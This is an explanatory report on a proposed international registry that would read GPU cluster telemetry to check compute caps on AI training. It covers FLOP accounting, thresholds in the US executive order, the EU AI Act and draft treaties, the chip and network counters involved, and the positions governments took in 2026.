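# Read-only GPU cluster telemetry for an international compute registry

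## The proposal and the assumptions behind it

An international compute registry is a proposed body that would list the world's large AI computing clusters and read automatically collected data on how they run. It would use this data to check whether the companies and states running the clusters keep to safety limits. Its access would be read-only, so it could not change, slow or stop a machine. No such body exists. The idea comes from research, mostly since 2023, on how countries could verify an agreement about AI, and it borrows from nuclear safeguards and arms control.

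### Compute as the point of control

Compute is the amount of calculation that computer chips do, or their capacity to do it. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Large AI models need far more operations than one chip can do in a useful time, so developers spread the work over many graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit AI because they do many small calculations at once. A GPU cluster is a large number of GPUs or other AI accelerators connected by networks fast enough for them to work on one job.

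Those jobs are mainly training and inference. Training sets or changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Inference runs the model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question, without changing the weights. The same chips can often do both, which makes it hard to check a limit on only one kind of job.

A compute cap is a safety limit on the compute used in a training run, held in a cluster or put to a given use. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The reasoning is that models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and that more capable models may be more dangerous. Compute is a rough proxy for capability, because the link between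 them is an observed regularity and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability needs. The thresholds in the reviewed proposals differ by a factor of ten thousand, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

The proposal focuses on compute mainly because the other ingredients of AI are harder to police. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm in moments and keep it on a disk. Chips are physical objects, and a big cluster of them needs a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Scholefield and colleagues quote a 2024 paper by Sastry and others that calls compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that outsiders can find it, suppliers can refuse it to a buyer, and inspectors can count it. Its supply also depends on few firms. A handful of companies design the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates most of them, and the Dutch company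 ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines used in the process.

That narrowness may not last, because China is building its own chip industry. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, an interested party because his government restricts chip sales to China, described it as "probably many years behind" in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is wrong, a registry that relies on counting chips from a few factories would also have to count chips from China's factories.

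### How the scheme would run

An operator, meaning the company or state body that runs a cluster, first files a declaration of where the cluster is, how many chips of each type it holds and what they are for.

The registry receives telemetry, a stream of automatic readings of how a cluster is running, such as power draw, utilisation (how busy the chips are) and network traffic. Data centres already collect much of this to find faults and pay their electricity bills.

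The registry compares the readings with the declaration and the cap to check whether they come from as many chips as the operator declared, whether the pattern of work fits the stated use, and whether the running total of compute is approaching the cap. If it finds a mismatch, it at first only asks the operator questions.

Suppose an operator declares 20,000 GPUs for inference, to serve a chatbot. People mostly use chatbots during waking hours, so the load should rise and fall. Instead, the readings show every chip close to full load for three weeks without a break, with heavy traffic between chips, which looks more like training. The registry writes to the operator to ask why. The operator may be selling spare night-time capacity to customers with large batch jobs, and be able to produce the contracts, or it may have started a training run that it never declared. The readings alone cannot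 show which explanation is correct, but the registry would not have known to ask without them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a related but more demanding scheme called "compute accounting". A data centre logs what its chips do, and a verifier checks the log, for instance by re-running some of the listed jobs in a second data centre that both sides trust. If N chips were available for T hours and the verifier has confirmed V chip-hours of permitted work, N × T − V chip-hours remain unexplained. The operator must then show that this remainder is too small for a forbidden run.

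The subtraction helps show what telemetry is useful for. Readings of which chips were on, and for how long, are direct evidence of N × T. They are much weaker evidence of V, because they can show that a chip is busy but not whether its work is permitted. A registry with only telemetry would therefore know fairly well how much computing was done but have little information about what it was for.

### What counts as read-only

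Read-only access is the right to see telemetry without the ability to alter, slow or stop the cluster. Comparing it with three similar arrangements helps clarify what the term covers.

Under self-reporting, the registry must trust numbers that the operator writes down, whereas with telemetry the machines produce them. The operator still owns the machines, however, and an operator determined to cheat will try to make them report false numbers.

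In Scher and Thiergart's version of on-site inspection, inspectors would count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that declared chips do not leave. States could start immediately, with no new technology, and an inspector can notice a locked room that no power meter would reveal. Telemetry is meant to cover the weeks between inspections.

Remote control of chips goes further than either. One design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee or FlexHEG, places a tamper-resistant processor next to the AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, which is a very intrusive form of reading, and could also control which other chips it exchanges data with. Another idea throttles the links between chips without changing the chips themselves, so that a group of, for example, 128 chips can serve text to users but cannot efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart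 consider this one of the more promising options, but it isn't read-only, because it changes what the cluster can do.

Because the registry has no control over the clusters, it can report a violation in progress but cannot stop it. However, a government that would never give a foreign body an off switch for its data centres, or risk a hacker finding one, might accept read-only monitoring.

Two cases test the definition. The first is a monitoring program that the operator installs on its own machines to send readings out. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for GPU owners, uses a program that the customer installs. Such programs often run with high privileges, which could let them do much more than read, so whether the registry's access is read-only depends on who can change the program. If the operator inspects the code of every version before installing it, and the connection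 accepts no commands from outside, the registry has read-only access, even though the program uses a little of the machine's time. If the registry can push updates without the operator's approval, its access is not read-only, because it could push an update that halts a job, even if it has promised not to.

The second case is a registry that receives only a monthly summary. This access is clearly read-only, but whether it counts as telemetry depends on how the summary is produced. If the operator's staff compile it, it is self-reporting, however precise the figures. If the machines compute it automatically from their own readings, and the registry can check the underlying record when a figure looks odd, it is coarse telemetry. The definition doesn't depend on how often the registry receives data, but frequency matters a good deal in practice, because a monthly average can hide a week of intense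 work and the summary may arrive after a training run is over.

### The six assumptions

The scheme needs all of the following to be true, at least approximately.

1. *The cap is stated in quantities that telemetry reflects.* A cap on FLOP or on the size of a cluster has some connection to power draw and chip-hours. Other proposed limits have none. Scholefield and colleagues report that the campaign group PauseAI would also regulate models whose capabilities are expected to exceed GPT-4's, and that other researchers have considered the quality of the training data. No reading of a cluster's electricity use bears on either. Even with FLOP there is a dispute over what to include, since some researchers would count only the first and largest stage of training and others would add later refinement and inference.

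2. *The readings identify the regulated activity.* If the cap applies to training, the registry has to distinguish training from everything else. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying work from measures such as power consumption is "likely difficult" when the adversary is a well-resourced state. They are more hopeful if the verifier gets temporary access to the code, which would provide correctly labelled examples to learn from. That is already more than telemetry.

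3. *The readings are true.* Cryptographic signatures can show that a reading came from a particular chip, but only while the chip's private key stays secret. Someone who extracts the key can sign whatever they like. Scher and Thiergart raise this danger for chips that report their own location, and it applies equally to chips that report their own workload.

4. *All relevant clusters are in the registry.* An undeclared cluster sends no telemetry. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onward than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. They also warn that distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, could let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips combine for a large run. The registry might then have to include some fairly small facilities.

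5. *The disclosure is tolerable.* Telemetry shows how much capacity a company has and when it is busy, and some of this concerns its customers, or the armed forces of the state it sits in. If operators or governments find the exposure too great, they will refuse to join or will thin out the data until it proves nothing.

6. *A suspicious reading brings a response in time.* The registry can only ask, so somebody else has to act, and before the forbidden run is finished. Research on verification often leaves this part out; Scher and Thiergart expressly set enforcement aside. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend does provide for it, by giving a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to pause development.

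These assumptions can fail separately. The registry would miss a forbidden run in an undeclared warehouse even if every declared cluster reported accurately, and forged readings could hide a run even if the list of clusters were complete. A registry that catches only one violation in three may still deter an operator who has a lot to lose, but a state that expects a decisive advantage from cheating may accept those odds. How good the telemetry has to be therefore depends on who is likely to cheat, and most of the verification literature assumes the harder case, a capable government.

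### From Shavit's proposal to a draft treaty

Much of the present discussion starts from Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from the AI company DeepMind. Shavit proposed that firmware on AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. The developer would record enough about its training run to prove later how those weights were produced, and inspectors would sample chips and compare their snapshots with the record. Governments would also track the chip supply chain so that nobody could amass a large stock of untracked chips. The design relies on stored evidence and occasional inspection, and does not require a live feed to an outside body.

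A second group of proposals turned to cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies could verify their customers' identities and keep records of large users for the government. These proposals do involve telemetry, since a provider can see how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and some of the traffic between the chips. But the provider reads this data under national law and passes on only what the law requires. Providers that train models on their own clusters would be reporting on themselves.

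Some proposals use "registry" to mean a registry of AI models rather than of compute. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers file information about their models with a national authority, including the compute used to develop them. This would not need telemetry because developers would report the information themselves.

The treaty proposals mostly concern the limit and the institutions around it. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who suggested the 10^21 FLOP threshold in 2023, wanted member states to meet at least yearly in Geneva to review it. According to Scholefield and colleagues, others added a second threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could train models. Telemetry becomes a more definite part of the plan in the work of Scher and Thiergart, who list high-level chip measurements among the possible ways to check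 a declared workload, and then in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025). The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with training limits stated in FLOP, tracking of AI chips and verification of how their owners use them. It includes measurements of power and network traffic alongside inspectors and cameras.

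None of these proposals quite matches the scheme described above. Those that include telemetry combine it with something more intrusive, usually inspection. Researchers who assume a hostile state have not been willing to rely on anything as unintrusive as a registry with only read access.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and UN member states to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries the next day and noted that the United States, China, Britain,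 France, Japan and India were missing. The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The appeal also does not mention chips or data centres, so "verification" could mean testing models.

By contrast, a White House official had said that the United States would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). It largely succeeded at a ministerial meeting in North Carolina, where the G20 countries unanimously endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles, which advise against new regulatory bodies for AI (Eastland, *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*). Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye are G20 members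 that also signed the September appeal for a possible new institution, so either they see no conflict between the two texts or they don't take the principles very seriously.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its agenda includes sharing testing methods and a direct line for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). The alert line would be of some use to a registry, which needs somewhere to report suspicious readings, but each government decides for itself what to send.

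The November meetings in Shenzhen produced no agreement on AI regulation. President Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that President Xi called for AI to stay under human control. The American position may be less fixed than the speech suggests, since Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that both leaders want regulations. Bessent also announced an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding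 appeared in no written statement after the talks, so a registry would have no written rule to check conduct against.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out the plan's four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* describes this as "independent verification of development". No major government had come closer to the subject of this report by then, though the plan does not mention reading data from clusters.

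The G20 leaders meet in Florida in December 2026 to consider the Carolina Principles for formal adoption. On 4 December, before the meeting, The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would outline his ideas there and that his government had spoken of a regulatory "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could start a registry without waiting for every country to join, but unless the United States or China joined, it would collect telemetry from only a minority of the world's AI chips.

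## What a compute cap limits and how compliance is calculated

A compute cap can take four forms. The registry would need different evidence for each, and telemetry suits some much better than others.

### Four kinds of cap

Most proposals cap the total FLOP in one training run. To check compliance, the registry has to know how much arithmetic the chips did and which part of it went into the same model. Telemetry gives a fair estimate of the amount, but it doesn't show how the work was divided among training runs. If 20,000 chips work steadily for five months, the operator may have trained one very large model or ten smaller ones, and the readings could look much alike.

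A cap on capacity limits the number of chips in a cluster, or their combined speed in FLOP/s. This is the easiest kind of cap to check, because the registry mainly needs an inventory. If every chip reports its identity and type, the registry can add up their speeds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two proposals with an outright ceiling on speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s. These ceilings equal roughly 10,000 and 100,000 NVIDIA H100s, the chip that researchers in this field use as a unit of measure.

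The hard part of a capacity cap is defining a cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require monitoring for any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. Under the draft, chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Monitoring would also be required if a cluster's chips together have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. This condition is meant to hinder training across many small groups of chips. A registry could read link speeds and memory sizes from the machines, but would find it harder to establish whether two distant sites are sharing a job.

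Under a ban on training that still allowed inference, operators could keep running existing models but not make new ones or change old ones. The registry would have to find out whether any weights had changed, but ordinary telemetry does not include the weights and provides only indirect signs. For example, Scher and colleagues note that training with 2025 algorithms needs much more bandwidth between chips than inference does.

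The remaining kind of cap limits the share of compute that goes to a particular use, such as AI research. The nearest proposal is in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote at the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They want governments to prepare thresholds for when automated AI research becomes severely risky. Past such a threshold, companies would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that this "pacing" would do more good than harm.

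Suppose a rule allowed a company to use at most 20% of its compute for AI research. Telemetry could measure the company's total compute but not the share used for research, because a chip does the same arithmetic whether the model it runs is writing code for a bank or for the company's own next model. The registry would therefore also need the company's job records and some reason to trust them.

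### Two ways to count a run

For a cap on total FLOP, the registry can count from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

It can also count from the model:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The formula's factor of six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to correct the weights takes about four more. Training a dense model, in which every token passes through all the parameters, therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP for a trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens. Many recent models send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, and for those the formula needs the smaller number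 of parameters in use.

Telemetry can supply most of the hardware count, since it covers chips and hours, and the manufacturer's data sheet gives the peak speed. Utilisation is harder to measure. In the formula, it means the share of peak arithmetic that a chip achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Monitoring tools often report the share of time in which the chip was active instead. A chip can be active all day and still do only 40% of its peak arithmetic, so a registry that used the active-time figure would overcount by a factor of 2.5. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating utilisation for a known workload as an open research problem, and a registry with only telemetry would not know what the workload was.

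The model count depends on the number of parameters, the number of tokens and whether the run began from an existing model, which only the developer knows. The registry could ask for these facts and compare the resulting count with the hardware count. If the hardware count is 10^26 FLOP and the developer's figures give 3 × 10^25, the chips did other work, much of their computation was wasted, or the developer understated the run. Baker and colleagues describe a version of compute accounting in which the declared work must add up to a total obtained from power meters.

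Both counts also depend on the number format. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and an H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, so an operator could argue that a run in 16-bit or 8-bit numbers hardly counts. Scher and colleagues close this gap by counting either 16-bit equivalents or operations in the format used, whichever is higher, so an operator gains nothing by switching to 8 bits. The registry still has to learn which format the chips used, because it could miss half of the operations if it wrongly assumed 16 bits.

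### A run of 10^26 FLOP

Take a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a cluster of 20,000 H100s. Each chip can do at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 40% is a plausible utilisation for a large run:

20,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s

At this speed the cluster reaches the cap after about 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs needs about 15 days. With monthly reports, the registry would have several chances to notice the smaller cluster's run, but the larger cluster could start the day after one report and finish two weeks before the next.

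A registry that doesn't trust any utilisation figure can assume that the chips ran at full speed. At that rate, the 20,000 chips would take 58 days to reach the cap in 16-bit format, or 29 days in 8-bit format if every 8-bit operation counts in full. Until then, the registry can be sure that nobody has broken the cap on this cluster, provided that the inventory is right. After that, it has to estimate utilisation. By day 146, the total is 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP if utilisation was 30%, which is well under the cap, or 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP if it was 50%, which is over the cap. A reading that shows only that the chips were busy is consistent with both totals.

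Energy use provides a partial cross-check. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them draw 14 megawatts and use about 49 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 146 days, before cooling and other equipment. The cluster of 200,000 uses the same amount in a tenth of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a whole facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, which would raise the example's totals to 20 megawatts and about 70 GWh. Much higher electricity use would suggest that the building holds undeclared chips, while much lower use would suggest that many of the declared chips stood idle or had gone elsewhere. Energy use is weak evidence of utilisation, though, because a chip that is waiting for data still draws power.

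### Thresholds in law and in proposals

The best-known American threshold triggered a reporting requirement, not a cap. Executive Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Because the order counted integer operations, developers could not avoid the rule by switching to integer arithmetic. The order also came close to creating a national compute registry. Anyone who acquired a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre with links of over 100 gigabits per second, had to report its location and computing power.

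President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The newer Order 14409 creates a category of "covered frontier models", but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the oversight as voluntary and short of formal licensing.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the law then treats it as posing a systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51* page, text consolidated to 27 July 2026). A provider can contest this by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. Compute is a first filter here,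 so a mistake leaves the developer with some paperwork and argument, whereas under a hard cap the developer would lose the model.

Scher and colleagues propose hard caps that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training is further training of a model after its first and largest stage, and under their draft it includes any training of a model that existed when the agreement began. They include the lower limit because, by their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models are openly available and nobody can recall them, but an agreement could still forbid large modifications. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would see the code and training data before the run began.

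The last two columns below use the same assumptions as the example above.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Source | Consequence | Time for 20,000 H100s | Time for 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | Report to the government | 146 days | 15 days |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk | 15 days | 35 hours |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | Ban on training | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |
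| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues | Ban on post-training | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | Prior approval and monitoring | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |

A two-minute job on 200,000 chips is unrealistic, but the table shows how quickly a large cluster can reach a low cap. At 10^24 FLOP, even daily telemetry could arrive too late to catch a run on such a cluster. A registry enforcing such a cap would need to know about runs in advance, as the draft's approval procedure requires. It would also need a list of exemptions, because the draft lets its technical body authorise larger runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

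The EU counts training compute cumulatively for each model, but the draft sets its post-training limit per run. A developer might therefore try several runs on the same model, each just below 10^23 FLOP, and inspectors would have to notice the pattern when they approved the runs. Telemetry would show the same chip-hours under either rule.

Other proposals would permit much larger runs. In the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, one bans runs above 10^25 FLOP and two ban only those above 10^27. Andrea Miotti, whose 2023 proposal with Wasil contained the 10^21 figure, is the lead author of one of the 10^27 proposals, a 2025 plan that starts regulating at 10^25. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and that they chose low numbers for that reason.

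### Whether the cap tracks the danger

A registry could measure all of this perfectly and still enforce the wrong limit. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model used fewer than X operations does not prove that X was a good limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they settle for limiting compute because a developer can estimate the FLOP before training, while nobody can confidently predict the model's abilities.

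Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and others that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take 10^22 in a little over four years. By the draft's arithmetic, 16 H100s can do 10^22 FLOP in about a week, and their owner would not have to declare the chips or report the run.

How soon this happens depends very much on the rate. The same hundredfold fall would take almost seven years if the compute needed halved each year, and two years if it fell tenfold each year. The estimate predates OpenAI's o-series models, which made extra computation at the time of use a main way to get better answers, so it may describe current methods poorly. Progress is also uneven. Ho and others credit one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving,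 or around two years of progress at the average rate.

As the threshold falls, the registry has to watch more and smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring known chips stays feasible but costs more, because more actors are able to break the rule, while finding hidden clusters gets much harder. Better hardware also makes clusters easier to hide, because the same compute fits into a smaller building. Scher and colleagues conclude that a compute cap cannot last without restrictions on research into more efficient training. They would verify those restrictions through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, since a better algorithm can start as an idea, which power meters cannot detect.

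Reinforcement learning makes it less clear what a cap on training should count, because it combines inference and training. A model attempts a problem many times (inference), a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely (training). Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the model generates ten attempts and learns from only one, generation takes about 20 operations for every 6 used in learning. A cap that counted only the weight updates would miss more than three quarters of this work, excluding scoring.

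The draft by Scher and colleagues includes reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run, which suggests that the whole process should count, including generating the model's attempts at tasks. But a developer could generate those attempts in one data centre and send only the useful ones, as text, to another for training. The first data centre would look as if it were serving a chatbot. To enforce the broader definition, the registry would have to know how a model's outputs were used, which telemetry from the chips that produced them cannot show.

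A cap on training compute does not limit the compute used to run a model after training. A developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies at once. Scher and colleagues accept that their framework depends on stopping before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous to run. After that, an agreement would also have to control inference, by more invasive means. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. That judgement already looks dated. Fist and colleagues, writing in 2026, see empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, though they think it less clear how much this would accelerate AI capabilities. If models can do the research, a cluster running only permitted inference may help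 make the training cap obsolete.

Defenders of compute caps reply that the thresholds can be changed. The American order required the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds regularly, and the EU Act lets the Commission amend its own. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The agreement would also provide for tests of the medium-sized models that inspectors had approved, to give early warning if smaller runs were producing more capable systems.

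Revising the cap is a good response to slow and visible progress, but a revised cap applies only to future training, and models trained under the old one remain in use. An emergency change under the draft lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either of the Council's initial members, the United States and China, could veto it. The EU rule doesn't settle whether its threshold should rise or fall. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the threshold should follow algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency, while under Article 51 it should "reflect the state of the art". It has to fall as algorithms improve if the aim is to catch every model with a given level of capability, but it may have to rise as developers use more compute if the aim is to single out the most advanced models. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

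Another option is to cap a cluster's capacity in FLOP/s. The cap applies to training, reinforcement learning and inference, so the registry doesn't need to decide which of them a chip is doing. It can check compliance from the inventory, which is the easiest part of the telemetry to verify. A cap slows large runs but doesn't prevent them. A cluster at the proposed ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s, working at 40% utilisation, would still reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days, though that would give other governments time to react. Better algorithms weaken this protection too, and the cap would stop a company from adding chips to a cluster at the ceiling even if it only needed them to serve more chatbot customers.

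## The telemetry a registry would need

Data centres already produce most of the readings a registry would need, but keep them in separate systems. The chips count their own activity, a scheduler lists the jobs, network switches count traffic, and the building has meters for electricity and cooling. Each system helps answer a different question about a cap.

| Source | What it measures | Typical interval | Who controls it | Question it helps to answer |
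|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic chip counters | How busy and hot each chip is, and how much power it draws | 1 second to 1 minute | Operator, using the manufacturer's software | How many chip-hours did the cluster use? |
| Finer chip counters | Activity of the arithmetic units, traffic on direct links between chips | 1 second to 1 minute | Operator, using the manufacturer's software | How much arithmetic did the chips do? |
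| Job scheduler | Which chips each job had, and when | At the start and end of each job | Operator or cloud customer | Which chip-hours belong to the same run? |
| Internal network | How much data machines exchange, and with which others | Seconds to minutes | Operator | Which chips worked together? |
| External network | How much data enters and leaves the site | Seconds to minutes | Operator, though the telecoms company can also measure it | Is the site sharing a run with another site? |
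| Power and cooling meters | Electricity and heat of racks and the whole building | Seconds for racks, often 15 minutes or more for billing | Operator, except for the electricity company's own meter | Does the building hold more chips than the operator declared? |

### Counters on the chip

NVIDIA's GPUs report their condition through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), a set of functions that monitoring programs on the same server can call. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine NVML counters once a second to distinguish training from other work:

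- GPU utilisation: the percentage of time in which the chip was running any program
- memory utilisation: the percentage of time in which the chip was reading or writing its memory
- memory used, in megabytes
- power draw, in watts
- temperature, in degrees Celsius
- the clock speed of the streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the arithmetic, in megahertz
- the clock speed of the memory, in megahertz
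- data sent over PCIe, the connection between the chip and the rest of the server, in megabytes per second
- data received over PCIe, in megabytes per second

Every NVIDIA GPU since the 2016 Pascal generation has these counters. According to Rahman and Tajdari, reading them doesn't measurably slow the chip and reveals no weights or training data.

The counters are good evidence of chip-hours. They also improve the registry's estimate of the most arithmetic a chip could have done, because peak speed is proportional to clock speed. A chip that runs for a month at two thirds of the clock speed assumed in its data sheet can do at most two thirds of the data-sheet arithmetic. But the counters don't measure the arithmetic actually done, because NVML's GPU utilisation only measures how much of the time the GPU was active.

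Tensor-core activity is a better measure. Tensor cores are the parts of the chip that multiply matrices, which is most of the work in a large AI model, and NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) can report the share of clock cycles in which they were active. This would help with the earlier example of 20,000 H100s, where compliance with the cap depended on an unknown utilisation figure. The registry would still need to know the number format, because the general tensor-core counter combines all formats. The counter would also include work that the developer later discarded.

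DCGM can also report traffic on NVLink, the fast direct connection between GPUs in the same server or rack. Rahman and Tajdari recommend adding both measures. They write that their classifier learned to recognise the NVLink traffic of large training jobs. But none of their nine counters measures NVLink, so the classifier must have relied on side effects such as changes in power draw.

Collecting more detailed telemetry can slow jobs down. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE that reads 24 counters through a debugging tool and adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. A job that normally takes a day would take 13 to 54 days. No operator would accept that for continuous monitoring, so a registry must choose from counters that chips can report during normal work.

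### Which chips belong to the same run

Suppose an operator splits the 20,000 chips in half and runs them until they have done 10^26 FLOP in total. If both halves train one model together, the run reaches the cap, but if they train separate models, each run reaches only half the cap. The nine counters could look the same in both cases, because they measure how much data left a chip over PCIe but not which chip received it.

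The timing of the readings hints at which chips are working on the same job. Chips in one run tend to pause together, for instance when the software saves a copy of the model, so a thousand chips whose power drops in the same second are probably doing the same job. However, an operator can stagger the pauses, and separate jobs with the same settings can have similar patterns of pauses.

Counters also cannot show that two periods of activity belong to the same training run. A developer can stop training, save the weights and continue a month later on different chips, and the registry would have no reason to add the two periods together.

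The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines (such as Slurm or Kubernetes), has some of the missing information. It usually records who submitted a job, which machines the job received, and when it started and stopped. The registry can use these records to add up each job's chip-hours. A resumed run normally gets a new job number, though, so the operator would also have to state which jobs belong to the same model.

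If a customer rents 4,000 GPUs from a cloud provider for a year, the provider's records may show a single rental, while the customer's scheduler divides the GPUs among hundreds of jobs. The registry would then need the customer's records, although its agreement is with the provider.

Scheduler records are also easy to falsify, because the operator can edit the database. They are close to self-reporting, but a registry can catch careless falsification by checking them against the chip counters, for example when a GPU listed as idle is drawing 600 watts.

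Network data is harder to fake because it has to be consistent with how the machines work. In one common form of training, each half of the cluster holds a copy of the model and works on different data, and the halves exchange their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per correction, each half sends 2 terabytes per step. If a step takes 30 seconds, that is about 530 gigabits per second in each direction. Two separate training runs would not need to exchange nearly that much data.

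To see this, the registry needs records of which machines communicated, because a count of the bytes passing through each switch port doesn't always reveal their destination. Developers can also reduce the traffic. If the halves exchanged corrections only once every 500 steps, the average would fall to about 1 gigabit per second, which ordinary file transfers could explain. Network data can therefore detect normal training methods well, but it detects runs designed to avoid detection less reliably.

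The same reasoning applies to traffic between sites. At four bytes per token, a chatbot that produces a million tokens per second sends out only about 32 megabits of text per second. If its data centre also exchanges a steady gigabit per second with another AI data centre, the registry should ask why. Encryption doesn't hide the volume of traffic, and it usually doesn't hide which site is at the other end. But the operator may be backing up data, or serving video instead of text.

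### Power and cooling meters

Power meters on racks and buildings can detect equipment that sends no telemetry, such as an undeclared server in a declared building. The registry can add up the power readings of the declared chips, allow for processors, networks and cooling, and compare the result with the building's total.

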